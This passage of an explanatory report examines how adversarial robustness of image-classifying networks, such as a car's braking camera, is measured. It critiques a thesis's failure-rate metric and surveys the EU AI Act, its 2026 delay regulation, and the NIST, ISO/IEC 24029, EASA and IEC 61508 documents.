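That comparison is seriously flawed because the researchers divided the number of errors by the time the computer took to classify the images. A network that gets 10 percent of images wrong has 10 failures per second on a computer that classifies 100 images per second and 100 on one that is ten times faster, although its answers are identical. A slow defence therefore looks safer than a fast one. The researchers acknowledge that faster hardware raises the measured rate, and that the defences improved it largely by slowing processing. A car's camera supplies a fixed number of images per second, so a test for a car should use that number to calculate the failure rate.

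The limit of 10⁻⁹ per second is also 360 times looser than 10⁻⁸ per hour. Even so, the conclusion that these networks fall far short is probably right. One attack, DeepFool, fooled the network on about 80 percent of images, which is far too many under any reasonable conversion.

The researchers treat the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use. But their attacks may miss the worst change to an image, and fog can alter an image far more than the attack budget allows. Failing this test is therefore conclusive, but passing it with only 100 images would be weak evidence of safety. Even if those images were chosen at random and the network made no errors, the result would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 percent.

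Meyers concludes from this study that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance, but the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that accuracy under one attack is a poor guide to accuracy under another. They used benchmark images and didn't test physical attacks or working machines. The adversarial retraining described in the study also gives attacked images a separate "adversarial" label, whereas PGD training keeps the correct label, so the results don't show how the best adversarially trained networks would perform.

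A later paper in the thesis introduces the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, which predicts failure under attack so that developers can reject vulnerable designs early. A manufacturer could run a low-compute check like this before the braking test, which needs at least 24,000 runs for two controllers and four conditions.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Protection must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article does not specify an attack, perturbation budget or maximum failure rate, and it does not require a proof. It does require the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness.

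Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to declare accuracy under attack. A network with high clean accuracy could therefore meet this duty even if its robust accuracy were zero. The *Article 15* page from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS recommends more thorough evidence, including documented error rates and recorded tests under difficult conditions, but this interpretation isn't legally binding.

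*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which concerns changes such as a shift in the data. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in another, so a manufacturer would need evidence on both. Article 15 also allows backup systems as a way to achieve robustness, whereas Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth excluded separate attack detectors because they read the safety standards as requiring each component to meet the limit by itself.

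The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I.

The reasons given for the delay include late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

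Neither date applies to a car's braking controller, even though its purpose is to prevent injury. The EU's vehicle safety regulation is listed in Section B of Annex I, as number 19 in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them.

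Article 15 can still affect cars indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Article 107* page, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain detailed rules on vehicle approval for AI safety components. Its *Article 109* page covers the corresponding rules on vehicle safety. Both provisions have applied since 27 July 2026, but they place a duty on the Commission, and manufacturers have to comply only once it has put the requirements into vehicle rules.

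Aviation law works in a similar way. Machinery moved to Section B in 2026, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. These could cover a camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near, which the Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page gives as an example of a safety function. Lifts remain in Section A, so Article 15 will apply directly to a lift's AI safety component if the lift needs an outside safety assessment.

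### What the technical documents add

Several technical documents describe methods in more detail. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks and defences in adversarial machine learning. ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and part 2 (2023) covers formal methods (mathematical proofs). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them.

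| Document | Tests | Proofs | Maximum failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | None specified | Not required | None |
| NIST taxonomy | Describes attacks, but requires no test | Lists formal verification as a defence | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Surveys statistical and practical tests | Surveys formal methods | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Not its subject | Explains how to prove robustness | None |
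| EASA guidance | Asks for checks of stability and of robustness in adverse conditions | Suggests formal methods as one option | None for attacks |
| IEC 61508 | Required | Recommended at higher safety levels | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour at the strictest level |

NIST's voluntary taxonomy lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against adversarial examples, and notes that all three have limitations. IEC 61508 is the only document in the table with a numerical limit, but its 2010 edition predates the term "adversarial example" and gives no method for counting failures that an attacker causes.

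None of these documents sets a perturbation budget for a braking camera. Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, a manufacturer could validly prove robustness to changes of either 1/255 or 8/255 per pixel. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the budget and justify it with evidence about what an attacker could do to that camera.
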